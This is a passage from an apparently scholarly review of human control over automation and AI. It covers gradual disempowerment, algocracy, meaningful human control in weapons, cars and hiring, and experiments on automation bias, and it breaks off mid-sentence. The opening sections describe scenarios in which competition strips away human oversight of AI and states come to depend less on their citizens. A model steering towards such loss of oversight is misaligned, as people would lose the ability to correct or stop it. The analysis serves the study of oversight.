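An employer who understood these limits could give each supervisor fewer machines, but competition makes that expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to those that hand decisions to AI, because AI will decide faster and be cheap to copy. The paper also predicts that people will stop training for work that AI may soon do, which would leave fewer people able to do it and give employers another reason to automate.

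Suppose six companies each own a dam upstream of a valley and sell the electricity it generates. An engineer at each dam approves every release of water. One company drops the approvals so that its AI controller can respond to electricity prices within seconds, and it earns more. The other five do the same to win back their market share. Once all six have dropped the approvals, none has an advantage, and no engineer checks the releases. Each company acted sensibly, but all six might have preferred to keep the engineers if they could have trusted the others to do the same.

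Dependence on a machine can grow without any competition, until switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on. For example, a water authority might install a controller and at first keep its night staff. After three quiet years it lets them go, and later it scraps the hand winches because nobody remembers how to use them. The town, which has not flooded for a decade, builds houses on the low ground by the river. Every step saves money or meets a need. The authority still has a working stop button and the right to press it, but this gives it little control because stopping the controller in a storm would now flood the houses.

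Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not take power away from people, who may keep effective decision rights, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A town also depends on the dam itself, but that dependence does not mean it has lost control. The authority needs a fallback, such as trained staff who regularly run the gates by hand. But a fallback looks wasteful in years without a failure, so managers under pressure are likely to cut it.

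Regulators can remove much of that pressure by requiring every competitor to maintain a fallback, as they require airlines to carry reserve fuel. This is a good answer where one regulator covers all the competitors, but a weaker one between countries, where Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry to push governments towards AI in the same way.

### Algocracy and gradual disempowerment

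An employer or a regulator could correct the losses of control described so far, but two further arguments concern the public's control over those who govern. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher used "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He argued that a legitimate government must produce good results and also let citizens take part in decisions and understand the reasons for them. An algorithm might allocate housing more fairly than officials do, yet leave applicants unable to follow or contest its reasoning.

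Danaher saw no easy solution. Rejecting the algorithms would mean giving up their benefits, and he doubted that human reviewers or better explanations would keep the systems understandable as they grew more complex. Comparison with ordinary government weakens his case, because few citizens understand the tax code and officials can hide their reasons. A published scoring rule may be easier to challenge than an official's hunch. His argument is strongest for learned models that no official understands either, because then nobody can explain the decision to a citizen who appeals.

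Kulveit and colleagues argue that the public could lose influence even if every decision came with a clear explanation. In their view, people steer large institutions explicitly, by voting and buying, and implicitly, because the institutions need them. A state needs workers who pay taxes and soldiers who obey orders, so it has reasons to educate people and avoid provoking them. The economy serves consumers because they have money, which most of them earn by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI did most of the work and guarded the government, the state and the economy would depend less on people.

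Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters tried to compensate by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, they would lose influence over the government instead. The state would no longer depend on taxing citizens' earnings, while citizens would depend on its payments, so it would also gain leverage over them. The researchers expect the loss to be gradual and easy to miss, because incomes and public services could keep improving while it happened.

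Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. They say this can make a government more independent of its citizens. Political scientists disagree about how far oil undermines democracy. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

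Pensioners also pose a difficulty for the argument. Most no longer work and none serve in the army, yet governments court them because they vote. Explicit control, such as voting, can evidently outlast economic usefulness, at least for one group in a state that still depends on everyone else, but nobody has seen a state that depends on hardly any of its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues identify a plausible way to lose control, but the evidence from oil and pensions does not show that democratic institutions would fail to prevent it.

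### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question whether AI will displace people that thoroughly or that fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and reorganising businesses around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to respond.

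They also deny that competition always rewards carelessness. Waymo developed driverless cars cautiously and still runs a taxi service, while Uber and Cruise gave up their driverless car programs after serious accidents. Customers and regulators can punish carelessness most easily when accidents are visible and can be traced to a company. The six electricity companies might escape punishment, since a flood caused by all their controllers together would be hard to blame on any one of them.

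Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, through methods that include audits, restrictions on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Where control means watching screens, Bainbridge's ironies and the limit on supervision apply. A mechanical stop that prevents a gate from opening more than halfway, by contrast, needs no attention from the operator, but it also removes responses she may need in a flood.

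The dispute with Kulveit and colleagues is about whether people will remain better than AI at enough tasks, including controlling AI. If they do, institutions will continue to need them. If AI instead becomes cheaper for nearly everything, slow adoption only delays the loss of human control.

### Whether anyone had control to lose

Some writers reject the question because they think nobody controlled these systems in the first place. In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward A. Lee (2021) answers no: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He criticises the belief, which he calls digital creationism, that technology results from deliberate design. He compares technology to the fishing boats of Brittany, as the French philosopher Alain described them. Builders copied the boats that came back, and badly made ones sank before anyone could copy them, so the boats'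 design depended as much on which ones survived at sea as on the builders.

In Lee's account, software engineers introduce variations, and users and existing tools determine which ones survive. Facebook and its users, for example, change each other. He thinks this is why privacy laws aimed at companies have achieved little, since people keep accepting terms they have not read. He also doubts that putting a person in the loop of an autonomous weapon would necessarily help, because machines are good at influencing people.

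Watson and Brezovec, whose idea of "attunement" Chin and colleagues discuss, reach a similar conclusion from the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. He described social systems as autopoietic, or self-producing. According to *Mind the Gap!* (2023), Luhmann held that each system communicates through its own basic distinction and that none can steer another. Law, for example, distinguishes legal from illegal, while the economy works through payments. A court can ban a release of water, but the ban affects the electricity market only as a change in costs, and the market responds in its own way. According to a University of Cambridge page, Watson extends the idea to technology, which he regards as a self-producing system rather than a mere tool or a force that determines what people do.

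Chin and colleagues count attunement as control when it works reliably. They add that if we deny control altogether, we can't distinguish a government that can steer events towards its goals from one that can't. Lee himself ends by saying that gentle nudging can turn a supertanker, which would also count as control by their standard if it worked reliably.

So whether people have controlled the direction of technology depends on the goal. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the refrigerants and other chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and production has since fallen by about 99%. Lee's claim is therefore wrong about refrigerants, though he may be right about online privacy.

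## Meaningful human control as a philosophical concept

By Chin and colleagues' definition, a water authority has control if it reliably keeps its lake between the two marks, even if nobody there could fairly answer for what its controller does. Meaningful human control is stricter than this. A system is under meaningful human control if it responds to human reasons and if others can fairly hold some person responsible for what it does.

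### Why pressing a button is not enough

The term "meaningful human control" came into use with *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy. The British government had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 military doctrine note said that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors if its control system applied the laws of war properly. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some limits for a mission, even if the weapon does everything else, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little.

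Article 36 wanted meaningful control over each attack. Operators and planners would need enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. An operator would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. A later briefing by the group (Article 36, 2015) added that control must amount to more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's instructions. The group didn't claim that its definition was complete. Roff and Moyes, writing for Article 36, use "meaningful" mainly to signal that governments and campaigners still have to agree on what the control consists of.

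Suppose a reservoir operator presses "approve" whenever a green light comes on. If she would press it whatever the program proposed, the gates would open at the same times without her. Yet if a release drowns a camper, her name will be on the approval. Blaming her seems unfair, because she had no information to judge the release by. Blaming the programmers may be unfair too, if they reasonably relied on her to check. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine causes harm and nobody has the knowledge and control usually required for being responsible.

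Putting a person in the loop therefore doesn't close the gap. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* gives several reasons, including that operators know only what the system shows them, have little time, and tend to accept what it proposes.

### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws its account of control from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has causes. Responsibility, in their view, requires what they called guidance control, which means that a person's action comes from a decision process that is her own and responds to reasons.

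A person's decision process responds to reasons if it would lead her to recognise strong reasons to act differently, and to act on them, in a good range of circumstances. A man with severe agoraphobia may know that he should go out to rescue somebody in the street and still be unable to leave the house. His decision process doesn't respond to that reason, so he isn't responsible for staying inside. A process is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it, which requires her to believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them. Brainwashing prevents her from taking responsibility in this way. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because she knows what she is relying on.

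Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to decision processes that happen partly outside a person's head. If an operator, a program and a set of gates together determine when water leaves the lake, one can ask whether the whole arrangement responds to reasons and whether anyone has taken responsibility for it.

Their version of the first requirement, tracking, is that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. They borrowed the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Roger Federer win match point at Wimbledon and switches off. She doesn't know that rain had stopped play and the channel was showing last year's final. Federer then also wins this year's final. Her belief that he is champion is true, but she doesn't know it, because she would have believed the same if he had lost. Similarly, a system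 tracks a fact only if it would have behaved differently if the fact had been different.

A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. It was right until it was given a photograph of a husky in snow. A reservoir controller might likewise prevent floods in a valley for ten years because it has learned to lower the lake every November, and then fail in a May storm.

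The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver can't steer properly when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

Tracing requires one person to understand both what a system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly what a weapon can't do but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Both kinds of understanding exist in the organisation, but no one person has both, so the condition fails.

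A system that passes both tests is under meaningful human control, but it isn't necessarily good. If a commander launches an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, because she wants the military advantage, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon tracks her reasons and that the crime traces back to her.

### Whose reasons a system should follow

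Tracking leaves open whose reasons count. The person in the driver's seat has reasons, but so do passengers, pedestrians and legislators. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, took up this problem for cars that switch between automatic and manual driving. They arranged reasons on a scale by how closely each influences the car's behaviour. Immediate intentions, such as braking now, are closest, followed by plans, such as getting home by six, and then by a society's values and laws.

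*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a simple rule for using the scale, which is that the car should act on the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In one example, Lucy wants to drive manually on her way home, so the car lets her. A few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction. Her wish to drive now conflicts with the more distant goal of safety, so the car takes over again.

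Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, then translated tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work on:

1. The system has explicit limits on where it may operate, and these are moral as well as technical. A hammer can injure a person, but that isn't an acceptable use of it.
2. People and machines have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. A car is dangerous if its driver thinks it is steering while its software leaves the steering to her.
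3. Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
4. Anyone whose decision shapes the machine's behaviour knows at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators can later find the human decisions behind any outcome.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues believe a system that completely lacks one of these four properties is not under meaningful human control. They don't claim that having all four guarantees such control.

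### A car that hands over to an inattentive driver

One of their test cases is a car that can usually complete a trip by itself, though its driver must supervise it constantly. She may take her hands off the wheel, and the car doesn't check whether she is watching the road. If it needs her, it displays a message and sounds an alarm. The manufacturer's advertising stresses how much the car can do alone.

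Suppose she is reading her messages when the car, travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, reaches roadworks that its software can't interpret. The alarm sounds about 110 metres from the barrier, four seconds before the car would hit it. She needs eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake.

The test for tracking is whether the car and driver together respond to the relevant reasons. The driver wants to get home alive, the road workers want to stay alive, and the law requires her to slow down, all of which favour braking. The software doesn't detect the danger well enough to brake, and the driver responds four seconds too late, so the car hits the barrier just as it would have if nobody had any reason to stop. Tracking therefore fails, no matter how many earlier trips went well. Tracking would have held if the car had slowed to a halt whenever its driver failed to take over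 in time.

Testing for tracing means checking what each person involved understands. The driver may know that others will blame her for a crash, but advertising has misled her about what the car can do. The engineers know that it can't handle roadworks, but they regard supervision as her job. If nobody else understands both what the car can do and their own responsibility for it, tracing fails as well.

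If she has instead had training that covered roadworks and reads her messages anyway, her responsibility traces back to that choice, as the drunk driver's does. But the car still hits the barrier, so tracking still fails. A clause in the manual telling drivers to stay alert may likewise help a court decide whom to blame without making the car any more responsive. The clause may also be unfair, given Bainbridge's point that people can't watch an uneventful process for long. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want designers to study whether drivers are able and motivated in practice to do what the system requires of them.

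### A manager who approves every ranking

The other test case is a hiring system. Applicants record answers to set questions, and a program scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The program learned from interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark and hopes to save money and hire a more diverse staff. Neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores. Suppose a manager makes the final decision and approves every ranking the program gives him.

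The employer has plenty of time, unlike the driver, and full authority to reject a ranking. But if he would approve any ranking, his approval doesn't depend on its merits, and whether the system tracks his reasons depends entirely on the program. He wants competent and varied staff, while the program scores applicants by their resemblance to employees whom earlier managers rated highly. To find out how far these criteria differ, he could submit pairs of recordings with the same answers in different voices. If the scores change with an accent that doesn't matter for the job, the program is relying on an irrelevant feature, like an image classifier that identifies wolves by the snow around them.

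Tracing fails even if the program passes that test. The manager knows that hiring is his responsibility, but he doesn't know what the scores measure. The supplier may know, but it regards hiring as the manager's decision. Kozlovski discusses a similar case from Baum and colleagues, in which an executive called Herbert rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to believe that it isn't. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for the discrimination, because he couldn't know that he was discriminating. He also can't explain the decision, beyond saying that the system recommended it.

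Herbert's choice to rely on a machine differs from a choice to toss a coin, because he thought he was relying on a fair assessment, whereas a person who tosses a coin knows it will pick at random. The coin comparison better fits an employer who buys the program knowing that nobody can explain its scores. That employer is to blame for the purchase but still has no one who understands the rankings.

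The car therefore fails the tracking condition regardless of what its driver knew, and the hiring system fails the tracing condition even if its rankings are good. These failures need different remedies. Better explanations of the car's software would not have stopped it at the barrier, and a faster response from the manager would not help April.

### Systems with no operator

Neither condition mentions an operator. The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of the public, and the person to whom its behaviour traces back may have stopped working on it years earlier. For example, a driverless shuttle on a fenced track can't recognise cyclists, but the fence keeps them out. It stops for obstacles, obeys its speed limit and halts if a sensor fails. An engineer has tested it, knows what it can't do, and has signed a certificate that makes her answerable for its use on that route.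 The shuttle plausibly satisfies both conditions even though nobody is watching it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for automated cars. Tracking depends on the fit between a machine and its surroundings, so engineers can sometimes improve it by simplifying the road instead of changing the software. However, this limits the shuttle to fenced routes.

Military lawyers and philosophers disagree about how far removed from an attack human control can be. Some insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think it is enough for a commander to follow proper targeting procedures when deploying the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can be exercised at a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures ensure it, because a commander may be unable to assess everything the procedures require. The same doubt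 applies to the engineer's signature on the shuttle's certificate. If she signed without testing the shuttle, her signature is no better evidence of control than the reservoir operator's approval.

### Reasons that conflict or leave the choice open

The rule that distant reasons override near ones is too simple. If a driver wants to break the speed limit on an empty road because her passenger is bleeding badly, the rule keeps the car to the limit, since traffic law is a more distant reason than her intention. The car's designers could add a still more distant reason, that traffic law exists to protect life, but then what the car does depends on where they place each reason on the scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave the question of which reasons a car should track to public debate.

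Herman Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that meaningful human control requires systems to track normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and not just whatever motivates the user. On this view, a commander who orders an unlawful attack would not have meaningful control. But Kozlovski gives the example of a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. A system that tracked only good reasons would protect people from bad decisions by taking away some of their control.

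Kozlovski's main objection is that even good reasons often fail to settle what to do. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't. Such options have no common unit of value. A program that scores one applicant at 81 and another at 80 may therefore show a difference that the employer's reasons don't support.

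This is also a problem for tracing. Suppose a program recommends giving a donated organ to one patient rather than another, and cites the first patient's age. If equally reasonable considerations favoured the second patient, the doctor can't justify the choice by repeating the program's explanation.

A weaker form of tracking can survive the objection. It would require only that a system never do what the relevant reasons rule out, and people making the same decisions can't meet a higher standard. This is enough for a car choosing between two safe lanes, but when the choice is who gets a job or an organ, somebody still has to take responsibility for it. Kozlovski mentions a proposal that systems should make no recommendation when reasons leave the choice open, though he warns that such systems may be of little use if these cases are common. A hiring program could at least show the close candidates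 unranked, which would give the manager an actual decision to make.

### What the control is over and what it is for

Others complain that the term means too many things. *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, a page from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, summarises an analysis by the philosopher Scott Robbins. He asks which people should have control, whether the control or the thing controlled must be meaningful, and whether people control the training data, the inputs or the outputs. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found the same ambiguity in debates on weapons, where people used Article 36's phrase without saying whether they meant control over weapons, their critical functions or individual attacks. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition.

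The ambiguity does harm when a supplier claims "meaningful human control" without naming the person or the decision. Naming both is an easy way to reduce it. For example, one can check the claim that "the manager has meaningful control over who gets an interview", which is false if the manager approves everything.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic has argued that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say what it is for. They may want safety, or they may want somebody to be responsible, and these can require different designs. Suppose cars that brake by themselves kill two people per billion kilometres, while cars that wait for the driver's confirmation kill five. With the second design, a person makes every braking decision, but three more people die per billion kilometres.

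Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that the responsible person need not be the driver. An engineer who understands the automatic brake and answers for it satisfies tracing, so the car can be both safer and under meaningful human control. They add that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not merely to find someone to blame afterwards. This reply is weaker if the safest brake is a learned model whose behaviour nobody can explain, because tracing then depends on how much understanding is enough. Kozlovski notes that the theory deliberately leaves this vague. If knowing how the brake usually behaves is enough, the conflict between safety and control mostly disappears, but so does much of the difference between the engineer and Herbert, who also trusted a system with a good reputation.

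### Whether anyone can measure it

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which suggests it could be measured. The factual half of tracking is partly measurable. Suppose engineers drive a car towards 900 parked vehicles and 100 sets of roadworks, and it stops for every vehicle but only 10 of the roadworks. It has responded correctly in 910 of 1,000 cases, or 91%. With 100 vehicles and 900 roadworks, the same car would score 19%. The score therefore means little until somebody decides which situations matter and estimates how often they occur.

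The moral half is harder, because there is no agreed way to weigh, say, a needless emergency stop against a greater risk to a road worker. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that morally relevant factors are hard to quantify and that people disagree about them. They say we have to judge case by case how much of each property is enough.

Engineers have nevertheless tried to make the concept more usable. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and proposes principles and a framework for any autonomous system. The framework divides a system into parts and identifies the people who influence each one, from the operator to distant regulators. Calvert also describes how he and colleagues earlier scored tracing for automated cars by estimating how far each person involved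 can exert meaningful control. One approach he reports from the weapons field uses if-then rules, which link what a machine is doing, where and how, to the human action required. Engineers can build such rules into a system, and inspectors can check them. For a car, one rule might be that if the route includes roadworks, the driver must take the wheel a kilometre beforehand.

Liu and Xu instead assign decisions by risk. AI may make routine decisions alone and propose moderate-risk ones under human supervision, but people make the high-risk decisions. They also require that human choices affect the outcome, which excludes a manager who can't change the ranking. But risk is a poor guide to who should act when time is short. Emergency braking is a high-risk decision, yet if the driver has to approve it, the car will brake too late.

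This work continues in, for example, Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026). Tracing scores and property lists can already expose a design in which nobody is both informed and answerable, but they can't establish whether an informed and answerable driver will look up in time, because that depends on how people behave when they supervise machines.

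## Experiments on people who supervise or rely on automation

Researchers can test whether an informed and accountable person will catch a machine's mistake in time. They give people an automated aid, make it fail at a chosen moment and count how many notice. The older experiments used simple automation that is now outdated, such as a program that monitors a few gauges, but they identified the problems that researchers have since looked for in AI.

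### Missed failures and automation bias

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a program watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the program detected stayed either high or low for one group and switched between high and low every ten minutes for another.

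After about 20 minutes, people using the program with constant reliability were catching only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people using the program with changing reliability caught about four-fifths. Participants whose only task was to watch for malfunctions caught nearly all of them, however reliable the program was. Those with other tasks seem to have shifted their attention to the work that wasn't automated, which is sensible as long as the program works. The experiment can't show how supervisors behave in a real plant, where they may wait months for a failure.

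People can also overlook a failure that their own instruments show. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other evidence. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues at the University of Illinois in Chicago compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), people with the aid made errors on about 41% of the events it failed to report, while people without it missed 3% of them. People with the aid did even worse when it gave wrong information.

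These figures cover only the events on which the aid failed, so they can't show whether it does more harm than good. Suppose its users respond correctly to everything it reports and miss 41% of what it doesn't. If it overlooks 5 events in 100, they miss about 2, while people without the aid miss 3. The aid makes people worse off only if it overlooks more than about 7 in 100.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, however, people showed less of this bias when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This gives some support to the tracing condition, though staying alert throughout a career is harder than doing so for an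 hour-long experiment.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

After a failure is noticed, somebody has to take over. People who only watch an automated process can lose the awareness and readiness this requires, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris tested it in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, until the program failed. Their role ranged from making every decision themselves to watching the program decide.

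People who had known less about the situation before the failure took longer to decide afterwards, and those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. The delay came from not having followed the situation. It can't have come from fading skill, which was part of Bainbridge's argument, because nobody forgets how to navigate in one session. The experiment measured the delay in a laboratory task, so it can't show how often such a delay causes an accident.

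Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). Few of the studies reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each study from least to most automated, ranked the results from worst to best, and calculated how well the rankings agreed:

rank correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

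Suppose people recover from a failure best with low automation, worst with medium and in between with high. Ranking the three levels by automation and by recovery puts one pair, medium and high, in the same order both times and the other two pairs in opposite orders, so the correlation is (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.33. A correlation of +1 would mean that results always improved with more automation, and −1 that they always got worse.

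Averaged across studies, more automation was associated with better performance on routine work (a correlation of +0.51) but worse performance after the automation had failed (−0.34). Awareness of the situation also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29). Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The trade-off seemed much stronger where automation chose actions as well as analysing information, and in those studies the correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90.

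That last figure is weaker than it looks. Six studies crossed the boundary, but only two of them measured recovery, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. The ranking method also treats a one-second delay and a one-minute delay alike if both are statistically significant. The analysis therefore supports the direction of the trade-off but doesn't show its size. In addition, most of the participants were students.

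### Nuclear control rooms and the dispute that followed

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results from students would hold for professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they asked licensed crews to carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, and varied how much of the work a computerised procedure system did. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and they handled faults no worse.

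*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 slide presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes four simulator studies of plant operation. In a 2009 study, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power. Experts flagged 17 episodes in which operators had probably fallen out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning examined these and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In a 2002 study, participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures and coped with failures equally well at every level of automation. However, most of them were engineers rather than licensed operators, and the reported statistics suggest that the study had only about six participants.

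Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections to the 2020 paper. The most important is that the procedure system never failed. A valve in the plant failed, and the system was still there to help the crew deal with it, so the study didn't test how well the crew managed without the system. The study also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

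Another objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness by asking operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that the lake's level is important without knowing that it has reached 44 metres. The operators' own ratings did suggest more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.

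They also point out that there were only eight crews. Comparing the same eight crews under two conditions gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large. The study could therefore have missed a substantial effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). In an earlier exchange, they had cited Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make laboratory results a poor guide to a control room. Other studies of complex work are mixed or favourable to automation. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe et al., tested several levels of automation in railway signalling. People reported less workload with more automation, even during disruptions, and their performance varied least at the highest level.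 For partly automated cars, earlier findings on workload and glances away from the road are mixed, according to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025).

Both sides in the nuclear dispute were defending their own earlier work, but Wickens and colleagues have the better argument about what the 2020 experiment tested. It shows that professional crews can use a working aid to handle a fault in the plant, but not that they can handle the loss of the aid. Nobody has yet tested the loss of the aid with enough professional crews to settle the dispute.

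### When people and AI do better together

Most AI tools in offices and hospitals give advice, and a person makes the decision. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments of this kind, published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3.

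When people alone did better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. In one study of bird identification, for example, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

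A calculation shows why it was so hard to beat the AI at the hotel task. Suppose a person and the AI judge 100 reviews, each either real or fake, and make mistakes independently. They will both be right on about 40 reviews and both wrong on about 12. They will disagree on the other 48, and the AI will be right on about 33 of those. To beat the AI, the person has to pick the right answer in more than 33 of the 48 disagreements. A combined score of 69% means getting only about 29 right. People who are much worse than the AI at a task are usually bad at telling when it is wrong.

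The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues averaged had widely different results, and the experiments predate the most capable AI systems. Most of the tasks had people choose between fixed options, so the averages are weak evidence about writing or design, where combinations of people and AI tended to do better. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent the rare mistake with the worst consequences.

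MASAI, a Swedish trial, shows that a better division of work between radiologists and AI can improve breast screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.0, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The trial can't show whether the AI would have done even better without the radiologists, or how well they will read scans after relying on it for ten years.

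### Whether overseers correct discriminatory advice

Accuracy is a poor test of oversight if the overseer's job is to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this kind of oversight in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an online experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

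The professionals followed the AI's discriminatory advice as often as its fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but their own prejudices still influenced those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

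Discrimination is hard for an overseer to catch partly because it shows up as a pattern across many cases, and the overseer sees one case at a time. Suppose a program compares 100 pairs of equally qualified applicants, each pair a man and a woman, and recommends the man in 70 of them. None of those 70 recommendations looks wrong on its own, because either applicant would have been a reasonable choice, so even a conscientious manager could approve them all. An auditor who had all 100 results would spot the problem.

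The experiment is good evidence that professional experience alone doesn't make people effective overseers. It is weaker evidence about what happens at work, because the applicants weren't real and nobody could complain or sue. Real companies can also give their staff statistics on past recommendations.

### Checking language models and AI agents

Language models pose a further difficulty, because they can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors could resist such answers in a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. One group got correct advice on all six cases,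 while the other got advice with deliberate errors on three of them.

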